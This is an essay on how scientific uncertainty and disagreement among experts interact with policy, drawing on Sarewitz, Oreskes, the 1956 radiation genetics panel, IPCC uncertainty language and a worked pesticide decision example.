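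Values can also enter through standards of evidence. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses the "hockey stick", a graph of temperatures over the past thousand years that shows a sharp recent rise. Steven McIntyre, who came from the mining industry, and the economist Ross McKitrick criticised the statistics behind it. Two climate scientists, Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann, replied that the critics guarded only against accepting a wrong reconstruction and ignored the risk of rejecting a correct one. The weight someone gives each error depends partly on whether they fear needless regulation or unchecked warming more, and they can make that choice while analysing tree rings, without mentioning politics.

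Discipline and outlook are only loosely linked. The philosopher who wrote that essay sat on the board of a food co-operative in Indiana whose members included ecologists and molecular biologists, many of whom thought genetic modification could be good for the environment. The members who wanted to ban genetically modified food were mostly not biologists. Sarewitz leaves open whether a discipline shapes its members' values or attracts people who already hold them, but the effect is much the same for an official choosing advisers.

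### Why uncertainty can grow

Sarewitz argues that uncertainty in political disputes is partly a lack of coherence among different sciences, and not just a gap in knowledge that research fills, as people usually think. He argues that it tends to grow as the stakes rise, because more institutions and disciplines get involved and check each other's claims.

His best-documented case is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury its most radioactive waste. Water seeping through the rock could corrode the containers, so hydrologists estimated how much passes through each year. In the early 1980s they estimated 4 to 10 millimetres. Further work lowered the estimate to between 0.1 and 1 millimetre, a rate low enough for the site to meet the federal safety standard, and more studies supported that range for the next 12 years. The Department of Energy, which sponsored this research,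 was also responsible for building the repository.

Under pressure from critics and outside reviewers, the department dug a tunnel to the depth of the planned repository. Scientists found radioactive isotopes from Cold War weapons tests in the rock there, 300 metres down, which meant that some water had seeped down from the surface in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then estimated how much water passes through the rock, and their combined range was 1 to 30 millimetres a year. Attempts to repeat the isotope measurements gave inconsistent results. Sarewitz writes that after twenty years of research, the uncertainty seemed only to have increased.

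Uncertainty grew at Yucca Mountain, but the case is a poor example of science making things worse. The earlier narrow range had been wrong, or at least far too confident, and a group of like-minded researchers had spent 12 years confirming it. In Kevin Zollman's simulations, researchers made the same mistake when they all settled early on one method. Political opposition to Yucca Mountain supplied the disagreement that the hydrologists lacked, and officials ended up with a less comfortable estimate that they had more reason to trust.

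Sarewitz makes a similar argument about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. For more than two decades the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had given a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Researchers outside the IPCC process got different answers. One group, for example, fitted a simple model to the past century's temperatures and found a 90 per cent range of 1.0 to 9.3°C.

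He also describes sitting on a National Research Council panel whose report was to have "Reducing Uncertainties" in its title. The panel wrote in its draft that more research might not soon reduce the uncertainty in climate projections. Reviewers objected, and the panel learned that the report would not be published unless the passage was removed. The final version left out that discussion, and the word "uncertainty" was dropped from the title. This is one participant's account, but it suggests why officials keep hearing that another research programme will settle matters.

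Parkfield, a thinly populated stretch of California's San Andreas fault, is at the other end of Sarewitz's scale. In 1985 government seismologists put the chance of a moderate earthquake there by 1993 at 95 per cent, and expert bodies endorsed the figure. None had come by the end of 2003. Sarewitz thinks a similar forecast for San Francisco would have drawn so much scrutiny that nobody would have claimed 95 per cent.

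### Settling the values first

Sarewitz asks why people keep conducting these disputes as arguments about science if research cannot end them. Part of his answer is that advocates want the authority of facts, and politicians who prefer to do nothing can say they are waiting for results. As a result, the real disagreement never comes up. For example, trade rules let countries restrict genetically modified food only on grounds of scientific risk, but in many European countries most people surveyed said they would refuse it even if it were safe, cheaper and better for the environment. They distrusted the companies and worried about what would happen to their farming and landscape. An argument about toxicity left out these concerns, and it also left the value behind the rules, open trade, unexamined.

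Sarewitz therefore wants politics to come first. When a public controversy is stuck, he suggests a "quiet period" in scientific debate, during which people would argue openly about what they want. Anyone who made a scientific claim in a public forum, scientist or not, would have to state the values and private interests that bore on it. Once people had agreed on some goals, they could choose research to help reach them. He expects this to favour small steps that officials can correct, with scientists monitoring the results. He admits that the proposal may look frivolous, and he does not explain who would enforce it.

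Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, accepted most of Sarewitz's account of how science worsens controversies but objected to his remedy. They wrote that Sarewitz had shown that values run all the way through scientific work, yet wanted to separate the two again by holding the debate over values without science. They preferred to bring natural scientists into a discussion about how provisional and socially shaped their advice is. Sarewitz and the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. answered in *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg* (2005) that most scientists have neither the time nor any incentive to study the sociology of science, and that doing so would not end a political conflict. In their view, conflicts end when one side gains enough power to impose its choice, or when somebody finds an option that both sides prefer to continued fighting.

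The objection is partly unfair, since the rule would attach values to scientific claims without banning them. But it is right about the order of events, because people often discover what they value by learning what is at stake. Nobody could have debated values over the ozone layer before chemists warned that industrial gases could damage it. The reply is persuasive about how conflicts end, but it doesn't answer this point. It also sets a low standard for politics, since a settlement that one side imposes may last only as long as that side's power, as happened with Yucca Mountain.

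### The cases since 2004

In July 2002 Bush signed the resolution that let the Department of Energy apply for a licence to build the repository. Sarewitz used this to show that politicians can act while uncertainty is growing if power is concentrated enough, though he doubted the controversy was over. The department applied in 2008. The next administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and the repository still hasn't been built.

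The earthquake struck Parkfield on 28 September 2004, eleven years later than forecast and at about the time the article appeared. The seismologists were right about the place but wrong about the date, which supports Sarewitz's view that they had been overconfident. But his claim that low stakes caused their overconfidence rests on a comparison with a hypothetical San Francisco forecast, so the earthquake could not test it.

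Two of his climate examples have held up less well. In 2004 satellites and weather balloons seemed to show the lower atmosphere warming much more slowly than the surface, and Sarewitz described the discrepancy as a source of credible facts for people who doubted global warming. In 2005 researchers found an error in how one group had corrected its satellite data for drifting orbits. The corrected records came much closer to the surface record. More research had largely settled the dispute over the global trend, although some differences remained, particularly in the tropics.

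Estimates of climate sensitivity also narrowed, but more slowly. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4.0°C, half as wide as the old one, by combining several kinds of evidence, including past climates, recorded warming and the physics of clouds. The range narrowed even though the stakes and the number of disciplines involved had both increased since 2004, so uncertainty does not always grow with them. Evidence from the additional disciplines eventually ruled out some of the values that the others allowed. This took about forty years, which is far longer than regulators can wait.

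In 2025 Mexico more or less settled the maize dispute politically by writing a ban on planting genetically modified maize into its constitution, although the molecular biologists and ecologists had not reconciled their views.

The political dispute over climate in the United States did not narrow as the scientific one did. The country joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Sarewitz had written that resolving the satellite discrepancy "would not really solve anything", and he was right about American politics. But the citation record doesn't show the parties moving further apart as they cited more science, which one might expect if more research made disputes worse. Furnas and colleagues found that the proportion of policy documents citing any science rose from under 20 per cent in 1995 to over 35 per cent in 2020, while the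 share of papers cited by both parties stayed roughly level over the period they studied.

### Doubt that somebody paid for

Sarewitz treats the two sides of a controversy as roughly alike, and this is the part of his account that the work of the historian Naomi Oreskes most calls into question. He opens his discussion of facts with two publications from the summer of 2003. A book by two conservative institutes, the Hoover Institution and the George C. Marshall Institute, accused liberals of distorting science, and a report by the Democratic congressman Henry Waxman accused the Bush administration of the same thing. Sarewitz suggests that if everyone politicises science, perhaps something about science makes this likely.

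*From nuclear winter to climate change* (Oreskes, 2015) recounts the history of the Marshall Institute, drawing on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), which Oreskes wrote with Erik Conway. Three physicists who had advised the US government during the Cold War founded the institute in 1984 to defend Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, which most American scientists and engineers opposed. They said that there was no consensus and that the media owed their side equal time. They used the same method against research on nuclear winter, and then on climate change. Oreskes and Conway found that the founders and their allies also disputed the evidence on acid rain, the ozone layer, asbestos and second-hand smoke.

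When the same few people find the science unsettled in many unrelated fields, and always in ways that argue against regulation, the complexity of nature probably doesn't explain their doubts. Some of those who used their arguments deliberately tried to keep voters in doubt. Demeritt (2006), in *Science studies, climate change and the prospects for constructivist critique*, quotes a leaked Republican strategy document that advised candidates to "challenge the science", because voters' views would change if they came to believe the scientific issues were settled. Demeritt adds that fossil fuel money had paid for much of the campaign against the IPCC.

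In a footnote, Sarewitz says that he does not excuse deliberate manipulation, but that eliminating it would have little effect on the problem he describes. That may be true of maize or the minimum wage, but for climate change it seems too generous to the doubters. His earlier essay, *Science and Environmental Policy*, had called the expert consensus on global warming "illusory". Yet Oreskes, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, notes that the IPCC had already found strong evidence of human influence by 1995, and that in December 2004 *Discover* magazine listed the emergence of a consensus among the year's top science stories.

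A quiet period would be a poor response to manufactured doubt. Scientists could still speak if they declared their values and interests, but those who tried to expose the campaign would have no more authority than the people running it. Whoever is causing the harm would also profit from any delay if the law already favours them. It would be better to publish who funded a claim and what else the same people have disputed. Sarewitz's rule about declaring interests would help with that, and is the part of his proposal most worth keeping. But Oreskes and Conway attribute the physicists' behaviour largely to a belief that environmental regulation threatened economic freedom, and after that is made public, citizens still have to decide how much regulation they want.

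Paying people to cast doubt on science also works only on those who think they must have certainty before they act. The abstract of *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* describes demanding scientific "proof" as a clever and surprisingly effective tactic, since scientists can falsify claims but cannot prove them. Sarewitz and his critics agree on this point. If politicians no longer expected science to settle policy decisions, a think tank would gain much less by casting doubt on a study.

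### The ban on DDT

Oreskes (2004) argues in *Ciencia y política pública*, the Spanish translation of her article, that waiting for absolute proof is useless and that the best scientists can offer is a temporary consensus on how to interpret the evidence, as Lövbrand and Öberg summarise it. She thinks such a consensus can be enough to act on, whereas Sarewitz would have politics settle a stuck dispute.

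One of her examples is *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. According to *Using science to perfect the world a tough proposition* (2003), a newspaper column about one of her talks, she presented the book as a case of successful policy without scientific proof. In 2015 she described what followed in more detail. The President's Science Advisory Committee reviewed the evidence on the insecticide DDT, and other federal and state agencies wrote their own reports. By the early 1970s both parties accepted that DDT did more harm than good, and in 1972 William Ruckelshaus, a Republican appointee who headed the new Environmental Protection Agency, banned its use in the United States.

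In the 1970s there was no scientific consensus on whether DDT caused cancer. A 2007 study of stored blood samples found a fivefold increase in breast cancer among women with high levels of DDT from exposure decades earlier. Ruckelshaus did not have to wait for that study, because the harm to birds and fish was well established and people cared about it. A regulator facing divided experts can often do something similar by looking for a point on which they agree and asking whether it is sufficient for the decision.

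Sarewitz instead attributes the American environmental laws of the time to a social and political consensus. He says knowledge about the environment was much thinner then than in 2004, when those laws were under constant attack. The two explanations are hard to separate with one case, because public concern about wildlife made the evidence matter, but without the evidence there would have been no reason to single out DDT. The same is true of the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, which Sarewitz attributes to a fortunate convergence of science and political interests.

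The later history of DDT complicates both accounts. In the 1990s the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, began a campaign called "Rachel Was Wrong", and others later blamed Carson for millions of deaths from malaria. The ban had never applied outside the United States, and American companies could still make DDT for disease control abroad. The evidence against DDT had become stronger in the meantime, so although the settled dispute reopened after much more research, the research did not cause it to reopen.

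### A strong claim and a weaker one

Sarewitz's stronger claim is that research makes political disputes worse. He comes close to making this a general rule in his 2000 essay, where he says that more research invariably prevents consensus in the short term and that science often does very little good in the political world. His cases show that research can worsen disputes, especially within the few years that a decision allows, but not that it usually does. Research settled most of the satellite dispute, helped get DDT banned, and, at Yucca Mountain, replaced a false certainty that suited the people in charge.

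The weaker claim, that science cannot settle a dispute about values, is almost true by definition, and nothing in the later record contradicts it. An economist can say how much a policy that raises some workers' income would put other workers' jobs at risk, but cannot measure how much risk is acceptable for that gain. The useful question in a given case is therefore how much of the dispute is about values.

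One way to find out whether more research could help settle a dispute is to ask the parties what they would do if the contested fact went against them. Some Europeans would refuse genetically modified food even if it were safe, so another feeding trial would not change their minds. Someone who opposes glyphosate only because of its link to lymphoma should be willing to drop the objection if that link disappeared, and the manufacturer should be willing to say what result would make it withdraw the product. Research can still persuade people who give such answers, but if neither side can name a finding that would change its mind, an official has good reason to stop commissioning studies to persuade them.

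Settling the values first can also intensify the dispute over facts. Since 2009, EU pesticide law has barred the Commission, with narrow exceptions, from approving an active substance that the EU classifies as a known or presumed human carcinogen. Legislators made that value judgment openly, years before the quarrel over glyphosate, much as Sarewitz would want. But because a single classification could then remove the weedkiller from the European market, both sides had strong reason to fight over the tumours in a handful of rat and mouse studies. If the law had instead required regulators to weigh the weedkiller's benefits against the risk to farm workers, toxicologists would still have disagreed, but less would have depended on one label.

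## What expert panels gain and lose by speaking with one voice

Officials who face conflicting studies seldom read them all. They usually ask a panel of experts for a single report. The European Commission, for example, relied on its agencies' opinions on glyphosate, and each opinion represented a group of people who may not all have been equally confident in it.

Whoever appoints a panel begins to shape its answer before it meets, by deciding which disciplines and known positions will be represented. A few members or staff write a draft, and the others ask for changes. When they can't agree on a sentence, they look for wording everyone can tolerate, and often make the sentence vaguer or drop it. Some members sign statements they would not have written because the alternative is to delay the report or resign.

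### Ten roentgens

In *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, the philosopher John Beatty (2006) examines a panel that had to decide how much radiation people could acceptably receive. In the mid-1950s, fallout from bomb tests was frightening the American public, and the US National Academy of Sciences set up six panels on the biological effects of radiation. The genetics panel's sixteen members included Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations. The chairman, Warren Weaver, was a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for some of the members' research.

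In June 1956 the panel recommended that Americans receive on average no more than 10 roentgens of man-made radiation to their reproductive cells by the age of 30. (The roentgen was the usual unit of exposure to X-rays and gamma rays.) Natural sources gave people about 4.3 roentgens over the same period. But the members had agreed that any dose causes some harmful mutations and that the harm rises in proportion to the dose, so genetics couldn't show that the limit should be 10 rather than 5 or 20. The choice also depended on the value of medical X-rays, nuclear power and weapons tests, and the members wrote that a more representative group should weigh those.

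They also disagreed about how to measure the harm. According to *Of Epistemes and Insects*, James Crow, one of the members, recalled that the main dispute was over the "genetic load" argument, under which each harmful mutation eventually causes some descendant to die early or have fewer children. Many members thought it misleading to equate human welfare with reproductive success. Muller saw the difficulty but knew no other way to estimate the total damage far into the future. The final text was a compromise that used the argument alongside others.

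The members published some of their uncertainty. Six of them had estimated how many mutations the next generation would inherit from a dose of 10 roentgens to the whole population. Their best guesses clustered around 5 million, and each thought the true figure might be ten times higher or lower. The members also noted that some colleagues did not find the calculation meaningful, and repeated that all geneticists came to the same basic conclusions.

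The toxicologist Edward Calabrese, who thinks low doses of radiation can be beneficial, accuses the panel of hiding much more. In *LNTgate* (2017), he reports finding nine written estimates in the panel's papers. He says that Crow, whom Weaver had asked to collate them, left out the three lowest, and that the remaining six differed by a factor of 750 rather than the published 100. Jan Beyea reviewed the same history in *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science* and found that the panel had suppressed no calculations, and that the evidence available at the time overwhelmingly favoured a straight-line relation between dose and mutations.

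The charge of fraud looks exaggerated, but Crow was certainly worried about appearances. He wrote to Weaver in March 1956 that the limits on the estimates were "so wide that the readers will, I believe, not have any confidence in them". Panels can hide disagreement without misconduct, usually because they worry about how it will look.

Beatty gives two reasons why experts might hide their disagreements. They may think the public is better off hearing one voice, as parents sometimes hide their quarrels over child-rearing from their children. They may also want to protect their standing, since people who see experts contradict each other may conclude that none of them knows the answer. Experts with a good record on earlier questions can point to that instead, so those without one are the most tempted. The economist Robin Hanson quotes these passages in a blog post, *Masking Expert Disagreement*,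 and asks whether we can infer that experts who hide their disagreements have a poor record or know less than they pretend. We can't safely infer this about any one panel, but readers who know that panels sometimes hide disagreement have reason to trust all of them a little less, including those that really do agree.

### A version the panel never saw

The Academy also published a popular version of the findings and sent it to every public library in the United States. Calabrese and Giordano (2022), in *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, found letters from 1960 in which four panel members, including Muller, complained that they had never approved this version. An editor from *Scientific American* had written it, and Weaver had accepted it in a hurry because the Academy wanted to publish on the same day as a British report.

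In its own text, the panel wrote that "practically all" radiation-induced mutations with detectable effects are harmful. The popular version changed this to "Human gene mutations which produce observable effects are believed to be universally harmful." Muller called this claim an "unpardonable overstatement" and warned that he would not stay on a committee that published things in his name without his consent. But he and his colleagues complained privately, nearly four years later, after an official had copied the sentence into a draft of the next report.

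Calabrese and Giordano suggest that the panel's members may have kept quiet because Weaver had promised to fight for more genetics funding if the panel made a good case. They admit that this is speculation. The members may just have thought a public correction would do more harm than the error.

Speaking with one voice also let a shared error go unchallenged. The panel had stated that genetic damage depends on the total dose, not on how quickly a person receives it. In December 1958 William Russell, who had been on the panel, reported that the reproductive cells of mice can repair some of the damage, particularly when the radiation arrives slowly. Until Russell objected, the draft of the 1960 report still stated that there had been no significant new developments.

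The panel did influence policy. President Eisenhower moved radiation risk assessment from the Atomic Energy Commission, which also built the bombs, to a new Federal Radiation Council, and the council almost immediately adopted the panel's straight-line model. If the sixteen geneticists had each given a different opinion, they would probably have had less effect on a powerful agency that wanted to keep testing.

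### Accepting a statement without believing it

Panel members can sign a report without lying about what they believe. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert describes groups as "jointly accepting" a view when the members commit themselves to letting it stand as the group's view, even if none of them personally believes it. But a member who later contradicts that view in public, without making clear that she speaks only for herself, gives the others reason to complain. This discourages members from airing their disagreements, so outsiders hear less about them than they would have without a panel.

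Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, think a group can speak as one without this loss. They argue that lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists, and that demanding unanimity damages both the discussion and its transparency. In their view, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and a minority that the others cannot dismiss improves that deliberation. They don't think a devil's advocate is an adequate substitute because, as Miller reports their view, effective criticism needs people who are committed to the dissenting position.

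Officials also lose useful information when a panel hides its vote count. Suppose eleven experts answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, and an official starts with no opinion. If the panel always presents the majority's answer as unanimous, the official should think it 75 per cent likely to be correct. If the panel publishes the count, the figure is 60 per cent after a 6–5 vote, 88 per cent after 8–3 and 99 per cent after 11–0. An official who must be at least 80 per cent sure before restricting a chemical could act on the 8–3 vote, but not on a report that hid the count. Real panellists read the same papers and talk to each other, so an official learns less from a real count than in this example, but she still learns something.

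Beatty and Moore recommend "deliberative acceptance". The whole group agrees that the discussion was adequate and that the conclusion can therefore stand as the group's view, while members who disagree with it remain free to say so. Miller comments that the proposal's realistic prospects remain to be seen. Some institutions already work similarly. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets one interest rate for the whole country by majority vote and publishes how each of its nine members voted.

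A scientific panel would have more trouble deciding which dissenters count. The physicists of the Marshall Institute would have claimed to be a minority that nobody could dismiss, and under this scheme the majority would have to judge that claim. The scheme also depends on the losing side agreeing that the process was fair, and people who are paid to prolong a controversy have no reason to agree.

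Miriam Solomon goes further and doubts that panels need to deliberate towards an agreed statement. In Miller's summary, she criticises the consensus conferences that the US National Institutes of Health held on medical questions, arguing that a consensus statement is premature if the evidence is insufficient and redundant if it is clear. A conference helps only in between, and the institutes usually missed that moment. She would rather combine judgments that people have formed separately, since some studies find that discussion makes groups more extreme. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply that these conferences answer questions that ordinary research doesn't address, about what doctors or officials should do with the findings, and that a panel can explain its reasoning in a way that a formula cannot. They seem right, since a doctor needs to know why a panel preferred one drug in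 case her patient differs from those in the trials.

### The ice that the 2007 range left out

Governments must approve the summary of each major IPCC report line by line, so the pressure to settle on one text is stronger than it was in 1956. In its 2007 report the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, depending on emissions. The range left out future rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, which the IPCC thought were too poorly understood to model. A reader who compared it with the 2001 report's range of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100 might have thought the worst case had become less severe.

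The summary did disclose the omission. It stated that the upper end of the range would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if the ice flow increased in step with temperature, and that larger values could not be excluded. But a range is easy to copy into a planning document, and planners often leave out the caveat.

Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and colleagues criticised the result in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). They granted that consensus had been useful for establishing that humans are warming the climate, but thought policymakers now also needed to hear about the extreme possibilities that a search for consensus tends to leave out. People anchor on numerical estimates of the expected outcome, and the 2007 estimates omitted the least understood part of the problem. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted the IPCC to give evidence from observations, past climates and theory a weight comparable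 to that of computer models, and to publish an account of where its authors had disagreed.

This failure differed from the one in Beatty's case. The IPCC scientists seem to have agreed that they couldn't quantify the ice, and the final figure covered only the part they could. But the effect on a coastal engineer is much the same, because a narrow range can mean either that scientists know a lot or that they left out what they don't know.

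The 2021 report kept the agreed range and put the extreme cases beside it. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, compared with 1995–2014. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, could not be ruled out because of "deep uncertainty" about ice sheets. Deep uncertainty means that experts or parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Elsewhere, the report discussed such cases as "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes and argued that anyone assessing risk should consider them even when nobody can put a good probability on them.

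This seems a clear improvement, and it didn't require the authors to agree about the ice. Someone building a beach car park can use the likely range, while someone choosing a site for a nuclear power station has a warning about the 2 metres.

### Evidence, agreement and confidence

The IPCC has its own vocabulary to tell readers how sure its authors are. Michael Mastrandrea, Christopher Field and colleagues (2010) set out the current version in a guidance note for authors working on its fifth assessment. Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Finally, they use both ratings to judge their confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high. They have no formula for this step, but confidence should increase with both ratings.

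Likelihood has a separate scale. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent. Authors should generally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. So there is up to a one in three chance that the true value for sea level falls outside the likely range, which is a large risk for anyone who treats the upper end as a maximum.

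"Low confidence" describes the state of knowledge, but a reader who sees it next to a 2-metre rise could easily take it to mean that the rise is improbable. The single label also hides some of the reasons for it. A finding may have medium confidence because a few studies all agree, or because many good studies conflict. More research would probably help in the first case but might not in the second, and an official deciding whether to wait would want to know which it is. Under the 2010 note, authors are supposed to describe the evidence and agreement behind their findings. Readers can often find this in the chapters, but the summaries usually print only the label.

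The authors also have to agree on the label, so they face the same social pressures when choosing it. The guidance note warns them that groups tend to converge on a view once someone has expressed it, and then become overconfident in it.

### Plural and conditional advice

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, thinks panels should not try to give a single answer when the knowledge does not support one. In *Keep it complex* (2010), he distinguishes four situations. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. Under ambiguity, they disagree about the outcomes themselves, such as which harms matter. Under ignorance, they can be sure of neither the outcomes nor the probabilities. He argues that official advice tends to treat all four as risk because doing so produces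 numbers.

One of his examples is a set of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of generating electricity. Many individual studies gave narrow ranges, but the results differed so much between studies that someone could use the literature to defend almost any ranking of the technologies. An official who saw only one study would think the costs were known fairly precisely.

Stirling wants advice to be "plural and conditional", setting out several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions behind each. A panel on glyphosate could have written that the herbicide probably causes cancer if animal and mechanistic findings can support a weak association in people, but that the evidence does not justify a classification if cohort studies must confirm the association first. The IARC and EU assessments differed on the human evidence in roughly this way. With such a report, officials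 would have had a single explanation of the dispute instead of two agencies' confident verdicts.

Roger Pielke Jr., who wrote with Sarewitz on the quiet period, proposes a role for advisers that fits this approach. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he imagines a visitor asking where to have dinner. A "pure scientist" only explains nutrition, a "science arbiter" answers the visitor's factual questions, and an "issue advocate" tries to steer the visitor to one restaurant. An "honest broker" describes all the restaurants and lets the visitor choose. Pielke thinks the first two roles work when people share the same goals and uncertainty is low, as when a town asks whether a tornado is coming. When goals conflict, he wants more honest brokers, and he thinks a committee with varied members can fill that role better than one person.

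One objection to conditional advice is that politicians will pick the conclusion that suits them. A minister who wants to keep a weedkiller on sale would quote the second glyphosate sentence and omit the first. Single-verdict advice doesn't prevent this when agencies disagree, since the minister can choose the agency she prefers. Conditional advice at least makes her choose an assumption in public, so opponents can ask why she requires confirmation from cohort studies before protecting farm workers but not before approving a new use. This only works if somebody with influence asks. In a closed meeting shortly before a deadline, the best-funded lobby may be the only one telling the minister which reading is reasonable.

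The objection is stronger when a law depends on the scientific finding, as the EU's bar on carcinogenic pesticides does. An agency that replied "it depends" would leave the Commission without the classification that the law requires. The agency has to choose a category, but it can publish its conditional reasoning and the vote alongside that choice, which would help the court or legislature that later reviews the decision.

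### How people react to disagreement

Crow feared that readers would lose confidence, and researchers have since tested similar claims. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen ran a survey experiment in the United States that varied how much agreement among scientists people read about, then measured their support for environmental policy. Even a modest amount of dissent reduced it. If this is generally true, a panel that publishes a small minority's view weakens public support for policy, and a company could do the same by finding a few dissenting scientists.

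Later work suggests that visible disagreement among scientists reduces policy support less when people already know the issue well. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of 10,527 people that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. People's estimates of the agreement rose by almost half a standard deviation. Their belief in climate change and worry about it rose by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and there was no direct effect on their support for public action. The experiment tested news of agreement, not disagreement, so it doesn't contradict Aklin and Urpelainen. But it suggests that impressions of consensus can change a lot without changing policy preferences much.

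The kind of doubt experts express also matters. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) tested this with sea-level predictions in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*. A national sample of Americans trusted the scientists more when the prediction came with both a best and a worst case than when it was a single figure. Adding only a worst case did not have this effect. The gain also disappeared when the scientists said that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. The 2021 IPCC summary included a similar statement about ice, and the experiment gives some reason to think it reduced trust in the scientists. That doesn't make the statement a mistake, since the planners who need the warning are a different audience.

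In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. Crow may therefore have worried too much about the wide limits, though the ranges in these experiments were far narrower than his.

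If one team puts the yearly chance of a flood at 0.5 per cent and another puts it at 2 per cent, a panel could report the conflict or an agreed range of 0.5 to 2 per cent. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) studied this difference in *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?* by asking American insurers to price cover for floods, hurricanes and house fires. The insurers charged more when the probability was ambiguous than when it was precise. They tended to charge more when experts conflicted than when they agreed on a range for floods and hurricanes, but less for fires.

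So a panel that writes "0.5 to 2 per cent" might make flood insurance cheaper without adding any knowledge about floods. The psychologist Michael Smithson had earlier found, in *Conflict aversion* (1999), that people generally prefer sources that agree on a vague claim to sources that make precise but conflicting ones, and trust conflicting sources less. These professionals showed a similar aversion for the two hazards that can bankrupt an insurer. If one team is right and the other has made a mistake, the agreed range may even be less accurate than the two separate estimates, because the truth is at one end and a panel that reports only the range hides that.

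How a panel records the minority can also mislead readers. Derek Koehler (2016), in *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*, showed people how many members of a panel of economists agreed or disagreed with various statements. Some people also read a comment from one economist on each side. Although they saw the same counts, the comments made them less able to distinguish the questions on which the economists largely agreed from those on which they were divided. A panel with two dissenters out of twelve would do better to print the vote beside the dissenters' reasons and give the dissent less space than the majority view.

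## Choosing one action from conflicting expert probabilities

An official who receives a panel's vote and both sides' reasons still has to decide. Suppose a regulator must approve, restrict or ban a new pesticide, and three groups of experts disagree about the chance that it causes serious harm. The epidemiologists put the chance at 1 per cent, the pharmacologists at 10 per cent and the toxicologists at 40 per cent. Under the restriction, only trained workers in protective clothing may spray it. The regulator has scored how bad each outcome is on a single scale that covers illness, lost harvests and money. I made up these numbers to show exactly how a decision is reached.

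| Decision | Loss if harmful | Loss if harmless | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 10% | Expected loss at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 100 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Restrict | 30 | 5 | 5.25 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Ban | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

An expected loss is the sum of the losses in each case, each multiplied by the chance of that case. For the toxicologists, restriction has an expected loss of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5, or 15. If each group chose the smallest loss in its own column, the epidemiologists would approve the pesticide, while the pharmacologists and toxicologists would both restrict it, even though their estimates of the chance of harm differ by a factor of four.

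A regulator can sometimes rule out an option without using the probabilities. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that nobody should choose an option if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. This rules out no option in the table. But if farmers replaced the banned pesticide with something worse, raising the ban's loss in the harmful case from 20 to 35, restriction would be better than a ban whether or not the pesticide was harmful, so the regulator could rule out the ban without knowing which experts were right.

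### How sure a regulator needs to be

Let p be the chance that the pesticide is harmful. Approving it has an expected loss of 100p, and restricting it has an expected loss of 30p + 5(1 − p). The two are equal when 75p = 5, or p is about 6.7 per cent. Above that figure restriction is better than approval, and above 60 per cent a ban is better than restriction. More generally, the threshold for restricting is c/(c + b), where c is the loss from restricting a harmless product and b is the loss avoided by restricting a harmful one. Here c is 5 and b is 70.

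So the regulator should approve the pesticide without restrictions only if it is more than 93 per cent sure that it is harmless. The philosopher Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that every scientist who accepts a hypothesis makes a similar choice. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so somebody has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we want to be much more confident that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. In the terms used here, suppose replacing the buckles costs 5 whether or not they are faulty, and selling a faulty batch costs 10. The threshold for replacing them is then 50 per cent, so a 10 per cent chance of a fault doesn't justify replacing them, though a 10 per cent chance of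 harm is enough to restrict the pesticide.

Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Rudner considered the objection that scientists can report a probability and let somebody else decide whether it is high enough. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has made a value judgment anyway. This answer is weak, because a toxicologist can be 40 per cent sure of something without accepting the hypothesis that its probability is 40 per cent. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them.

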